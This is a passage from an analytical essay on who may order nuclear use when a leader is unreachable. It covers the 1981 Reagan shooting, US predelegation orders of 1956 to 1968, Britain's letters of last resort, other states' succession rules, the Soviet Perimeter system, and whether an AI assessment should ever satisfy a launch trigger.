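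Neither Weinberger nor Haig had launch authority under the public law. Bush did not have it either, because nobody had invoked the 25th Amendment. The authority still belonged to Reagan, who was unconscious. On a strict reading, no conscious person could lawfully have ordered a nuclear strike while Reagan was under anaesthetic, unless he had given someone authority in advance. Weinberger spoke of taking "initial steps" so that forces could move faster later, and nothing he said on the published tapes shows that he believed he could order a launch.

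Weinberger used his position to change the readiness of the nuclear forces. When he learned that a Soviet submarine was about two minutes closer to its possible targets than usual, he had bomber crews already on duty move to their aircraft, which would save three and a half to four minutes. Haig had just assured reporters that there was no increased alert, and the two men argued about whether this counted as one. In an extract from his memoir in Time's *Alexander Haig*, Haig recalls beginning to suspect that Weinberger did not know what he had done. So while the two disagreed over who was in charge, the public and any foreign government listening heard an inaccurate account of what US forces were doing.

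The equipment was scattered as well. One football was near Bush. Allen had a duplicate brought from a closet in the military aide's office, and he told CBS News that he kept it beside him all afternoon. The Situation Room therefore had the nuclear plans, but nobody there was entitled to choose from them. The FBI had Reagan's authentication card. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan shooting resulted in tussle over A-code card* (1981), the attorney general let the bureau keep it for the time being, and Reagan got it back two days later. The White House denied that this had weakened national security. If Reagan had been fit to command before then, however, he would not have had the card he normally used to prove his identity.

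Officials did consider a transfer. Fred Fielding, the White House counsel, had a draft manual on presidential disability and briefed the Cabinet members present. Sunstein recalls in *The 25th Amendment* that the senior lawyers at the Justice Department left for the White House and asked him, a junior colleague three years out of law school, to work out the legal steps. At the hospital, Meese and two other aides, none of whom had any role in a Section 4 declaration, also discussed using Section 4 but dropped the idea when they heard that Reagan would recover. Bush, who did have a role, reached the White House at about seven in the evening and confirmed with a small group that they would not use it.

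The decision was understandable, since the danger to Reagan had passed and a formal transfer might have alarmed people. It also left unclear for several hours who held launch authority. To close that gap, a government would need a rule that took effect when the president lost consciousness, without waiting for colleagues to decide that the situation was serious enough.

### Planned medical transfers

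Presidents have found it much easier to hand over power when they know in advance that they will be unconscious. Reagan did so for cancer surgery on 13 July 1985, from 11:28 a.m. until 7:22 p.m. He did not want to bind later presidents, so he wrote that he did not think the 25th Amendment's drafters had meant it for such a short absence. Most scholars Neale cites think he used Section 3 anyway. President George W. Bush invoked it openly for colonoscopies in 2002 and 2007, for a little over two hours each time. The 2002 procedure took 20 minutes, and he waited almost two hours more while his doctor made sure the sedative had worn off. President Biden did the same in November 2021, making Kamala Harris acting president for 85 minutes.

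The letters Neale quotes from these transfers pass on all "the powers and duties" of the office without mentioning nuclear weapons. Because launch authority comes from the office, the acting president presumably held it each time, and the president, even once awake, did not regain it until the second letter. How the White House handled the football and the authentication cards during those hours is not public. Neither are the contingency plans that presidents since Reagan have drawn up for an unexpected absence.

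### Succession, devolution and rival commanders

When a leader is unavailable, authority can pass by succession, in which the whole office goes to the next person named by law, or by devolution, in which only military command passes down a chain of officials and officers. In effect, Johnson's advisers were planning for devolution in 1964, and Weinberger was claiming authority through it in 1981.

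Succession has the stronger legal basis and keeps the decision with a civilian. Feaver and Geers object that it is slow, that an attack on Washington could kill most of the successors, and that few successors would know enough about nuclear plans to run a war. The secretary of agriculture, for example, is in the line of succession and could become commander in chief without having seen a strike option.

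Devolution gives command to people who know the system and already have the communications. However, Feaver and Geers doubt that American politicians would agree to let so much power pass automatically to the military, and they think the Supreme Court might find the arrangement unconstitutional. They also warn that it could produce "multiple presidents" if links to officials in the chain come back and then fail again.

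Suppose the president's aircraft drops out of contact at 10:00 and nobody can find the vice president. The secretary of defense takes command at 10:04. At 10:07 the vice president comes on the line, having heard that the president is dead, and takes over. At 10:10 the president's link returns. All three have acted in good faith and can prove who they are, but a bomber commander, who may already have heard from two of them, cannot tell from that proof which one holds launch authority at that moment.

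The law of succession reduces the number of people who could claim authority. In this example, the secretary of defense would have had no claim at 10:04. The danger remains, however, because the vice president was following that law on the basis of a false report.

The state also needs a rule for when a more senior claimant reappears. If the senior person always takes over at once, command could pass back and forth every few minutes because of a faulty link. If the current holder keeps command until a formal handover, command is steadier, but a living president could be shut out. The Succession Act mixes the two rules, since a Speaker who becomes available can displace a Cabinet member who is acting as president, but a higher-ranking Cabinet member cannot. For launch authority, only letting a returning president take over at once fits US law. Commanders would then need instructions to stop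 and ask if they receive conflicting orders. They might lose the chance to launch under attack by stopping, though the submarines could still respond later.

An adversary might add to the confusion. Hersman, Brewer and Claeys (2020), in *NC3*, warn that uncertainty about who is the country's authentic command authority "could be devastating", even if senior officials themselves have no doubts. They list deepfakes, AI-generated recordings of real people, among the methods an adversary might use. A convincing fake video of a president's death could appear while nobody can reach the president to disprove it.

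### Rules in other nuclear states

Other governments publish much less about this than the United States does. In the table, "official" means the rule appears in a constitution, a law or a government statement, and "inferred" means it follows from such a text or from past practice.

| State | Who may order nuclear use | Who takes over the office | Who may order a launch if the leader is out of contact |
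|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Official: the prime minister | Official: nobody automatically; the monarch appoints a successor | Inferred: "nuclear deputies" chosen by the prime minister. Unknown: their names |
| France | Official: the president | Official: the president of the Senate, then the government | Inferred: the interim president, once in office. Unknown: any faster arrangement |
| Russia | Official: the president | Official: the prime minister, temporarily | Inferred: the prime minister, once acting as president. Unknown: what happens if both are missing |
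| China | Official: the Central Military Commission commands the nuclear forces. Inferred: its chairman decides, with other party leaders | Official: the legislature elects a new chairman. Unknown: who acts meanwhile | Unknown |
| India | Official: the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | Official: the president of India appoints a new prime minister | Official: alternate chains of command exist. Unknown: who is in them |
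| Pakistan | Official: the National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | Official: the National Assembly elects a new prime minister | Unknown |

Britain separates the nuclear role from the political succession, so a deputy prime minister does not get it automatically. Declassified files show that Cold War prime ministers personally chose ministers as nuclear deputies, who could make the decision on nuclear use if the prime minister was dead or out of reach. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care with Covid-19 in April 2020, the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, stood in for him, but ministers refused to discuss whether that included nuclear decisions. Naming a deputy in advance avoids the kind of argument that Haig and Weinberger had, provided that the people who would receive the order know who the deputy is. Britain's letters of last resort, sealed orders aboard its submarines,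 are for use if the deputies are gone too.

Under Article 7 of the French constitution, the president of the Senate takes over if the Constitutional Council, at the government's request, finds by an absolute majority that the president is incapacitated. The interim president holds every presidential power except calling referendums and dissolving the National Assembly, and so presumably controls nuclear weapons. Like Section 4, this procedure is far too slow to use during a missile attack.

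Russia's constitution makes the prime minister acting president whenever the president cannot carry out the duties of the office, but sets out no procedure for deciding when that is the case. President Yeltsin set a precedent for planned absences in November 1996, when he transferred his powers, including control of nuclear weapons, to Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin before heart surgery and took them back about a day later. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have their own nuclear briefcases, but it is not publicly known whether either could lawfully order a launch without the president.

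In China, the Central Military Commission commands the nuclear forces, and the state president leads them only if he also chairs the commission. Xi Jinping holds both posts. If he died, the vice president would succeed him as state president, but someone else could become the commission's chairman, and no public rule names an acting chairman.

India is the only one of the six to have announced a general arrangement for backup command. In January 2003 its Cabinet Committee on Security said it had approved "alternate chains of command for retaliatory nuclear strikes in all eventualities". An adversary can learn from this that killing the prime minister would not prevent retaliation, but not whom else to attack. Because the committee did not say whether the alternates are politicians or generals, Indians cannot judge how far civilian control would survive.

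In November 2025, the 27th amendment to Pakistan's constitution abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well. It also created a commander of the National Strategic Command, an army officer whom the prime minister appoints on the army chief's recommendation. The National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, still formally decides whether to use nuclear weapons. But if the prime minister were out of contact, the officers who control the forces and the communications would now all answer to Munir, and no published rule names a civilian whose approval they would need.

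## Orders given in advance for a leader who cannot be reached

Succession and devolution both require someone to take over once the leader cannot be reached. Predelegation avoids that handover because the leader has already given orders to chosen subordinates, called delegates. They may act only if the conditions stated in those orders arise, and the leader keeps launch authority throughout. The United States had such orders from 1956 and kept them secret for decades. Declassified papers now show much of the wording, although censors have removed whole pages.

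### Eisenhower's orders, 1956 to 1960

The first advance orders covered air defence. In the mid-1950s the United States had very little early warning and no efficient way to send a nuclear order from the president to the forces. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, President Eisenhower asked whether a commander who saw enemy bombers on his radar, about to attack him, would not use every weapon he had. Knight-Boyle quotes the exchange and the policy that followed in March, which left any advance authorization to the president.

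In April 1956 Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. Detailed rules for intercepting aircraft followed in December, which may be why some histories date the decision to late 1956. The National Security Archive notes that air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the US nuclear arsenal in 1961, and that the last left service in 1986. Feaver and Geers think predelegation is easiest to justify for weapons like these, because they are useful only for a very short time and would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, which makes a mistake less likely to start a nuclear war.

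On 15 May 1957, State Department officials Smith and Bowie (1957) recommended in *Use of Nuclear Weapons* that the head of Strategic Air Command be allowed to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut him off from the president. On 22 May, Eisenhower signed an authorization that extended advance authority from air defence to three more situations: an attack on the United States from the sea, an attack on US forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. It was not to take effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them. That took more than two years, partly because Eisenhower kept finding fault with the wording.

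*Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes a draft from February 1957 that let a commander use nuclear weapons if he could not get a decision from the president. It also let him act when "in the judgment of the operational commander" there was no time to get one, even if he could still reach the president. But the draft ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited the number and size of weapons to what was necessary, and required an immediate report to the president.

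In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, James Lay, the council's executive secretary, pointed out similar problems in a draft from August 1958. The draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed "an immediate and vital military threat", but its example was one submarine trying to slip into a US port. It let commanders assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether, in a Middle Eastern war, it might belong to a country in the region. The draft also allowed strikes on every part of the attacking force, including parts on Soviet or Chinese soil. Lay warned that, with long-range weapons, this kind of defence might amount to retaliation.

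Eisenhower also worried about small incidents growing. In John Eisenhower's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958), the president asked what a commander should do if a submarine fired two torpedoes at an aircraft carrier, and whether he would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He cited the *Panay*, a US gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in 1937, as the type of incident he did not want turned into a major conflict. If China attacked, he thought US forces might hit the bases that threatened them, but should not drop large weapons on Chungking. His officials assured him that each commander's separate instructions would cover such cases. He kept the paper for further study.

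Eisenhower was equally concerned about who would hold the authority. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", according to Burr (2001). Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody. In November 1959 Eisenhower told Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, that he had written parts of the text himself, and asked Gates to brief the commanders so that they were all "of one mind". The commanders received their individual instructions in late 1959, and revisions to the general text continued until May 1960.

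### What the commanders could do

The delegates included the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. Feaver and Geers count up to seven three- and four-star officers with this authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. According to the National Security Archive (2001), the secretary of defense could also order retaliation if he could not reach the president or a successor. This may explain the 1964 White House note that put the power "in McNamara's hands", since as a delegate he would not have needed to be ahead of the Speaker in the line of succession.

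Commanders overseas could respond only to a large attack on "major" US forces, one with "the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". The attack did not have to be nuclear, so if Soviet troops and their allies had overrun US forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. His authority did not automatically extend to Soviet territory unless the United States itself was also under attack. The National Security Archive explains this limit as an attempt to stop a battle in Europe from turning into a general nuclear war.

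The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* assumed that the president would know about as much about an attack as the Defense Department did. It therefore required his order for retaliation unless immediate communication had become impossible. The commander also had to make sure that he did not take on the authority to retaliate "through accident or misinformation".

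The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and to use all means available to find out whether an attack had happened. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible.

That sentence treats silence as evidence of an attack. Eisenhower, however, insisted that a commander should know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had occurred, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Silence is stronger evidence when the commander has tried every link, because one broken cable would not cut them all. But a solar storm could disrupt many radio links at once, and a commander in mid-ocean would then hear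 the same silence as if Washington had been destroyed. The surrounding pages are still secret and may have required more proof. Strategic Air Command's version refers to an attack "authenticated through prescribed procedures", but there is no public account of those procedures.

The authority lasted only until it was "possible to communicate" with the president or whoever was acting in his place. On a strict reading, it ended when a link was restored, even if the commander had not yet noticed, so he would have had to keep trying to make contact after he began to act. The Atlantic instructions also required him to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets, so that the president could regain control of an attack already under way, though this would not work for missiles.

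### Furtherance and the change of 1968

Eisenhower showed John F. Kennedy the advance authorizations on 19 January 1961, the day before Kennedy took office. Eleven days later Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy kept the orders anyway. According to Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, he did not want to go against a major military decision by the man who had commanded the D-Day landings. The orders remained in force during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

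In January 1963 McNamara said predelegation was not in the US interest. He feared that a commander might mistake one accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and thought only the president should decide how to respond. But a year later he recommended that President Johnson approve updated predelegation instructions, by then code-named "Furtherance". Johnson approved them on 26 March 1964, on the understanding that they were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

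Bundy summarized its terms in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964):

| Situation | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | What he could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or through space | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
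| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | Yes, with every effort that did not endanger his command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom where their weapons would do the least harm to civilians. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons against purely military targets was a much less serious decision. That belief understates the danger of escalation, because a nuclear explosion at sea could provoke nuclear retaliation even though it would kill few civilians.

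The version Johnson's advisers described four years later was far more drastic. Tom Johnson's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) record a discussion on 14 October 1968 about what would happen if the president was dead or could not be found. Under the existing orders, an attack on the United States would bring "a full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever of them was responsible. Even a conventional attack called for a nuclear reply. A 1961 Joint Chiefs of Staff estimate, which Burr cites, gives some idea of the scale. The war plan of that time, carried out in full, would have killed about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China.

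Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, said, "This was dangerous." The orders fixed the response before anyone knew what the attack would be. They called for the same reply to a single missile launched by accident, or to a Soviet strike in which China had no part, as to an all-out attack. A commander who suspected a mistake could not choose a smaller response. If the other side had meant to fire only once, a full response would have given it a strong reason to fire the rest of its missiles.

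Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, proposed three changes. Commanders could limit the scale of a response and direct it at one country. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They would also receive two documents instead of one. Burr explains that the second summarized US agreements with other governments about nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

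The 1968 notes are hard to reconcile with Bundy's summary, which mentions retaliation only against the Soviet Union. Burr suggests that the 1964 instructions did not explicitly provide for sparing China. US war plans had originally treated the two countries as one set of targets. Under later plans a president could leave China out, but a commander acting alone might not have known that he could do the same. The documents also differ on whether the commander had a choice. Bundy wrote that the instructions "authorized" retaliation, while according to the notes a full response "was ordered". The notes are an aide's brief record of a conversation, so the word "ordered" is weak evidence that commanders were obliged to fire.

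### Passing the authority further down

A delegate can die or lose contact as easily as a president, so there is pressure to give him a substitute. Eisenhower's 1957 authorization allowed delegation no lower than the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, each of whom would have led tens of thousands of people. In December 1958 he insisted that nobody pass the authority even to officers at that level, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. By November 1968 the instructions for four commands (Strategic Air Command, Continental Air Defense, the Pacific and Europe) specified how the "personal authority" would pass to someone else if the commander was unavailable.

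Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, believed the authority had spread much further in practice. Around 1960 he studied nuclear command in the Pacific as an analyst for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he writes that the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed authority to subordinates, partly because atmospheric disturbances often cut radio contact between Hawaii and Washington. The commander of a small air base in South Korea told Ellsberg he would feel entitled to launch his aircraft on his own judgement if he lost contact and believed an attack was under way.

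Ellsberg was recalling interviews from more than fifty years earlier, and the declassified orders do not permit anything so broad. But his account is plausible because officers at each level faced the same problem as the president. An admiral who accepts that Washington could be destroyed will also see that his own headquarters could be. A rule against passing the authority on works only if someone checks what the delegates have told their subordinates, which is difficult when almost nobody is allowed to know that the orders exist.

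### What happened to the orders

Much less is public about the period after 1968. President Nixon inherited Furtherance, but Burr found nothing to show whether Nixon changed it in any important way. Feaver and Geers write that the government reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the predelegation arrangements dating from the 1950s. Research by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and later Brookings Institution analyst, indicates that predelegation continued at least until the late 1980s, so any revocation was either partial or later reversed.

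Reports conflict about the following decade. Knight-Boyle writes that successive governments reined predelegation in "until it was eliminated entirely", but gives no date. In March 1998, however, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed, and the White House declined to comment. Both accounts can be true if the last orders lapsed after that, or if the surviving elements were narrower than authority to retaliate. Burr in 2012 and Feaver and Geers in 2017 regarded the position at the time as unknown. US predelegation has probably ended, but outsiders have no proof, and a president could restore it in secret with a signature.

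### Britain's letters of last resort

Soon after taking office, each British prime minister handwrites identical letters containing advance orders to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. Each letter stays sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office. A commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and that neither the prime minister nor a nuclear deputy can give orders. The checks a commander makes before reaching that conclusion reportedly include listening for BBC radio broadcasts.

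The government has never published a letter. The historian Peter Hennessy, who has interviewed many of the officials involved, reports that the options include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the submarine's commander, and putting the submarine under an ally's command.

With either of the first two options, a civilian has made the decision and the officer only has to establish that it is time to carry it out. Eisenhower's orders left the officer to judge far more, including whether an attack was serious enough and, within limits, how to respond. The drawback of the British method is that the prime minister decides without knowing who attacked, why, or whether anything remains to protect. A letter that leaves the decision to the commander is ordinary predelegation to an officer of fairly junior rank, and no outsider can tell whether a given prime minister has chosen it.

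British commanders also have more time than US bomber commanders had in 1959. A submarine on patrol is very hard to find, so its commander can wait for days, try other channels and look for signs of a surviving government. Silence that lasts for days is much better evidence that the government has been destroyed than a brief silence, because a technical fault is likely to clear up in that time.

### The case for and against

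The main argument for predelegation is that it gives an enemy much less to gain by killing the leader. Feaver and Geers add that it costs almost nothing, whereas communications that could survive every attack would be ruinously expensive. They also consider it legally stronger than devolution. The president gives the order in advance, can make it as narrow as they like, and can take back control once communications return.

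A major objection to giving such orders in advance is that a delegate needs everything required to issue a valid order, including any codes that unlock the weapons. People further down the chain therefore could not tell a proper order from one that broke the president's conditions, so the safeguard is the delegate's own integrity and judgement. General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command until 1957, told a presidential commission that year that if he saw the Soviet Union massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The orders that Eisenhower later approved allowed LeMay's successor to retaliate only after a nuclear attack had happened.

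The balance of these arguments depends on which weapons would survive an attack. In the 1950s most US nuclear weapons were on bombers, which an attack could destroy within hours, so a delay in finding a lawful successor might have left nothing to fire. A state with submarines at sea can take a day to find a successor. For that state, predelegation helps only if an attack leaves no one in the line of succession alive and reachable for longer than the submarines can wait. A state whose weapons are all at a few known bases has a stronger case for predelegation, but it would be relying on officers who had very little time to check the facts.

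### Who should hold the authority, and on what evidence

The always/never problem applies to the number of delegates. As an invented example, suppose each delegate has a 50% chance of surviving a surprise attack and, in peacetime, a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of wrongly concluding that the conditions have been met. Suppose also that the delegates survive or err independently.

| Delegates | Chance that at least one survives | Chance of at least one wrong conclusion in 30 years |
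|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 88% | 9% |
| 7 | 99% | 19% |

Increasing the number of delegates from one to three raises the chance that at least one survives by 38 percentage points. Going from three to seven adds only 11 points and roughly doubles the risk of error, so a small, widely dispersed group is better than a long list. Civilians would preserve more political control than generals, but they would need regular training and an escort with communications, and an enemy may find them easier to locate. Governments can choose civilian delegates, as Britain has with its nuclear deputies.

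The orders could take effect on warning of an attack or only after nuclear explosions on national territory. Acting on warning allows launch under attack without the leader, so land-based missiles can be fired before they are destroyed. But the delegate would have only minutes to judge each false alarm. Waiting for explosions removes nearly all of that danger, though some missiles would be lost. For a state with submarines, waiting is clearly better. The orders would still need a threshold, because a single explosion might be an accident or a terrorist attack, as McNamara feared.

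The order should also specify what counts as proof. Silence alone is too weak, except perhaps for a submarine that can wait for days. A stronger test would require direct evidence of nuclear explosions from at least two kinds of sensor, as well as failed attempts to reach the leader and every available successor. But an enemy might destroy the sensors, leaving a loyal delegate unable to meet the test. The order could therefore allow a commander with damaged sensors to rely on other evidence after a fixed number of hours of silence.

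### How far the authority goes and how it ends

An order's scope includes both the targets and the delegate's freedom to refuse. A fixed, compulsory response might deter an enemy more, because the enemy could not hope that the delegate would hesitate. The drawback is that very different attacks can draw the same huge strike, as the Furtherance orders prescribed. A better order would let the delegate choose from limited options, forbid attacks on countries that had not taken part, and permit him to do nothing. But the more freedom he has, the more of the political decision passes to someone nobody elected to make it.

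The authority could be permanent or start only in a crisis. Permanent orders work in a surprise attack but leave the risk of error in place every day for decades. Orders that a leader activates in a crisis carry that risk for less time, but they would be in force when people are most frightened and most likely to believe a false alarm. An adversary that learned of the activation might also conclude that war was coming. Either way, the orders should lapse when the leader leaves office, as Britain's letters do. A new leader would then have to read and approve them, instead of leaving a predecessor's orders in place as Kennedy did.

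Reversion returns authority to the leader or lawful successor once contact is restored, but some of the delegate's orders may be impossible to undo. If a delegate sends bombers and fires missiles at 10:05 and the president comes back on the line at 10:15, the president can recall the bombers but not the missiles. The advance orders could therefore require the delegate to use recallable forces first, to keep calling the leader while they are in the air, and to try every link again before firing a missile. These pauses would give an enemy more time, which it might use to destroy more of the force. The delegate must also be able to verify that the returning leader is genuine, or an impostor could call off a justified response.

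Some secrecy is unavoidable, since an enemy who knew the delegates' names would attack them too. But keeping the whole arrangement secret defeats much of its purpose, because it cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. Total secrecy also lets a government mislead its own voters. When Barry Goldwater raised predelegation in the 1964 presidential campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed, and he did not correct himself after Bundy warned that Eisenhower might accuse him of deception. Feaver and Geers point out that presidential delegations should normally appear in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, and that the nuclear delegations never appeared there.

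Governments also cite allies' reactions as a reason for secrecy. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, expected the orders to leak and feared that allies would then restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their territory or even expel US forces. But the allies' stake is also a reason to tell them, since their cities might suffer the consequences. India has announced a backup arrangement without naming anyone, which reveals little. A government could also publish the general conditions for using the orders and brief a few legislators on the rest.

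### Whether an AI assessment could satisfy the trigger

The released parts of the US orders do not provide for a computer's assessment of an attack. Whether such an assessment would have satisfied the orders depends on their exact wording, and the drafts and instructions used several different tests.

| Test in the US papers | Could an AI assessment meet it? |
|---|---|
| The commander judges that there is no time for a presidential decision (draft of February 1957) | No. It could inform his judgement but not replace it |
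| The commander knows "in fact" that a nuclear attack has occurred (Eisenhower's standard) | Not alone. It is evidence, and a confident false alarm would leave the test unmet |
| Approved procedures have authenticated the attack (instructions of 1959) | Yes, if the approved procedures accept it |
| Communications are impossible (instructions of 1959–60) | Partly. Software can report dead links, but the commander must still try them |

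The procedural test needs the closest attention because someone could change its meaning without changing the order. A president might approve a procedure in which officers compare readings from several sensors. Years later, engineers might give that comparison to a machine-learning model as part of a routine upgrade. The delegate's authority would then take effect based on the output of a model that the president had never considered.

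There are still good reasons to give a delegate such a tool. An isolated commander may have a small staff and confusing data, and software could help distinguish a nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a large fire. It might also help with Lay's problem of the unidentified submarine by comparing its sound with recordings of known vessels. The orders required commanders to retaliate only against "the enemy identified as responsible", and identifying that enemy is hard for someone who has lost contact with the intelligence agencies.

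But the AI tool is least reliable when a delegate needs it. Most of its data would normally arrive over the same networks that connect the commander with the leader. If those networks fail, the commander loses contact with the leader and the model receives only part of its usual data. A single fault could then produce both conditions that trigger the orders, a false report of an attack and a failure to reach the leader. The commander might mistake these for independent confirmation of an attack.

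Sharing one model among several delegates would create the same problem as sharing one among command posts. Suppose, using the invented figures above, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wrongly reporting that the conditions have been met. Giving seven delegates one shared model instead of seven separate ones would cut the 30-year risk of a false report from 19% to 3%, but any error would reach all seven delegates at once.

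An order could allow for this by stating that an AI assessment never meets the trigger without other evidence, and by listing evidence that the delegate must obtain independently of the model, such as raw sensor readings or a report from someone who has seen an explosion. The order should also stop applying whenever anyone changes the software behind an approved procedure, until the leader approves the procedure again. Because modern software changes often, this rule would be inconvenient and could leave the delegate without a valid order during a crisis. That is a reason to keep learned models out of the authentication procedure and let the delegate consult them only for advice.

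## Letting a machine start or complete the launch

Eisenhower's delegates had to judge for themselves whether the conditions in their orders applied, and then decide whether to act. A state can hand some of that work to machines. Sensors and software might start a launch by establishing that an attack has happened and that nobody is in command. Other equipment might complete it by sending the order and firing missiles without their crews. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as "Dead Hand", that does some of both.

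### How Perimeter works

Soviet leaders feared decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. The journalist David Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that they thought American missiles could kill them within minutes. Centralized command made the danger worse. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book edited by the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, losing the central command post and the top leadership could have prevented any retaliation.

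Published accounts describe roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system, which gives command posts advance permission to retaliate. Podvig's book suggests that this permission would probably come with the "preliminary command", an order that connects the whole command network so that it can carry a launch order.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on national territory. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, list radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors.
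3. Equipment checks for contact with the leadership. In the version given by IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system shuts down if links to the General Staff still work and there are no further signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour.
4. If those links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
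5. The duty officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. For 20 to 50 minutes the rockets broadcast the launch order and authorization codes over the missile fields.

Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews. The duty officers therefore sit between two automated stages.

The arrangement resembles predelegation, except that equipment determines whether the conditions are met. Accounts differ on who must be out of contact. According to IEEE Spectrum, it is the General Staff. According to Podvig's book, it is the supreme commander, so generals in a working command post could retaliate after losing contact with the president. In either version, one nuclear explosion in Moscow might both provide the evidence of an attack and cut off contact, even if an accident or a terrorist bomb caused it.

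Perimeter could also make a false alarm less dangerous. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning can activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation remains possible even if the warning is real and the leadership dies. Without it, the leader might feel pressure to fire at once. This benefit depends on the system not launching by mistake during the wait, and on someone being able to turn it off afterwards.

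Soviet designers also used automation to restrain leaders. In the ordinary launch procedure, nobody could send a launch order until the early-warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal, usually from satellites and confirmed by radar. For a first strike, the supreme commander and the defence minister would have had to order the central command post to generate the signal by hand, whereas an American president can order a launch alone. This kind of automation is much safer than an automatic trigger, because a false signal only unlocks a launch that people must still order.

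### Whether a person remained in the sequence

The Independent, reporting research by Bruce Blair, who also studied US predelegation, described a system in which the command rockets fire automatically. After a coded instruction from the Kremlin, sensors would detect signs of an attack and activate the rockets. Blair had interviewed Russian scientists who developed the system, and said US officials had corroborated key details. He also cited a test on 13 November 1984, when US intelligence tracked the launch of a command rocket and, 40 minutes later, of an SS-18 missile that the rocket had fired by remote control. The test is good evidence that Perimeter can launch a missile without a crew, but it does not show whether a person launched the command rocket.

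Podvig's book confirms that the original plan was fully automatic. Once someone had activated the system, it would have launched the command rockets unless it received an order to stop within a set time. But "by all indications" the Soviet Union never deployed that version, partly because its leaders recognized that the process might be impossible to stop. The book describes the rockets as a reserve communications channel that people operate from a command center.

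Hoffman and Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on the system, also concluded that duty officers kept the final decision. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* similarly describes officers in bunkers who *could* launch the rockets if they had advance permission, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and no working communications.

People may disagree partly because they are describing different parts of the design. Vitalii Kataev, a former senior adviser to the Communist Party's defence department, said in a 1990s interview that "Dead Hand" was one of two ways to trigger the command rockets. An automatic trigger might have been designed, or even built, alongside the manual one.

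Most of the evidence suggests that a person remains in the launch sequence, but the sources are less independent than they appear. The chapter in Podvig's book draws mainly on Blair's and Yarynich's writings and acknowledges that there is "almost no information" about Russia's command system. Schwartz and Horowitz described the Soviet system as automated in the abstract of their 2025 preprint, but more cautiously as "semi-autonomous" in the published article.

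A duty officer could still stop a mistaken launch, but with little information to guide the decision. The officer would have sensor reports of nuclear explosions, dead communication links and orders that already permitted retaliation. It is not publicly known whether those orders also allowed the officer to refuse.

### What is known of Perimeter today

General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a later Interfax report claiming that Russia had modernized the system. The report relied on an interview with Viktor Yesin, who had been chief of staff of the missile forces in the mid-1990s and no longer held a post that would have given him routine access to the details.

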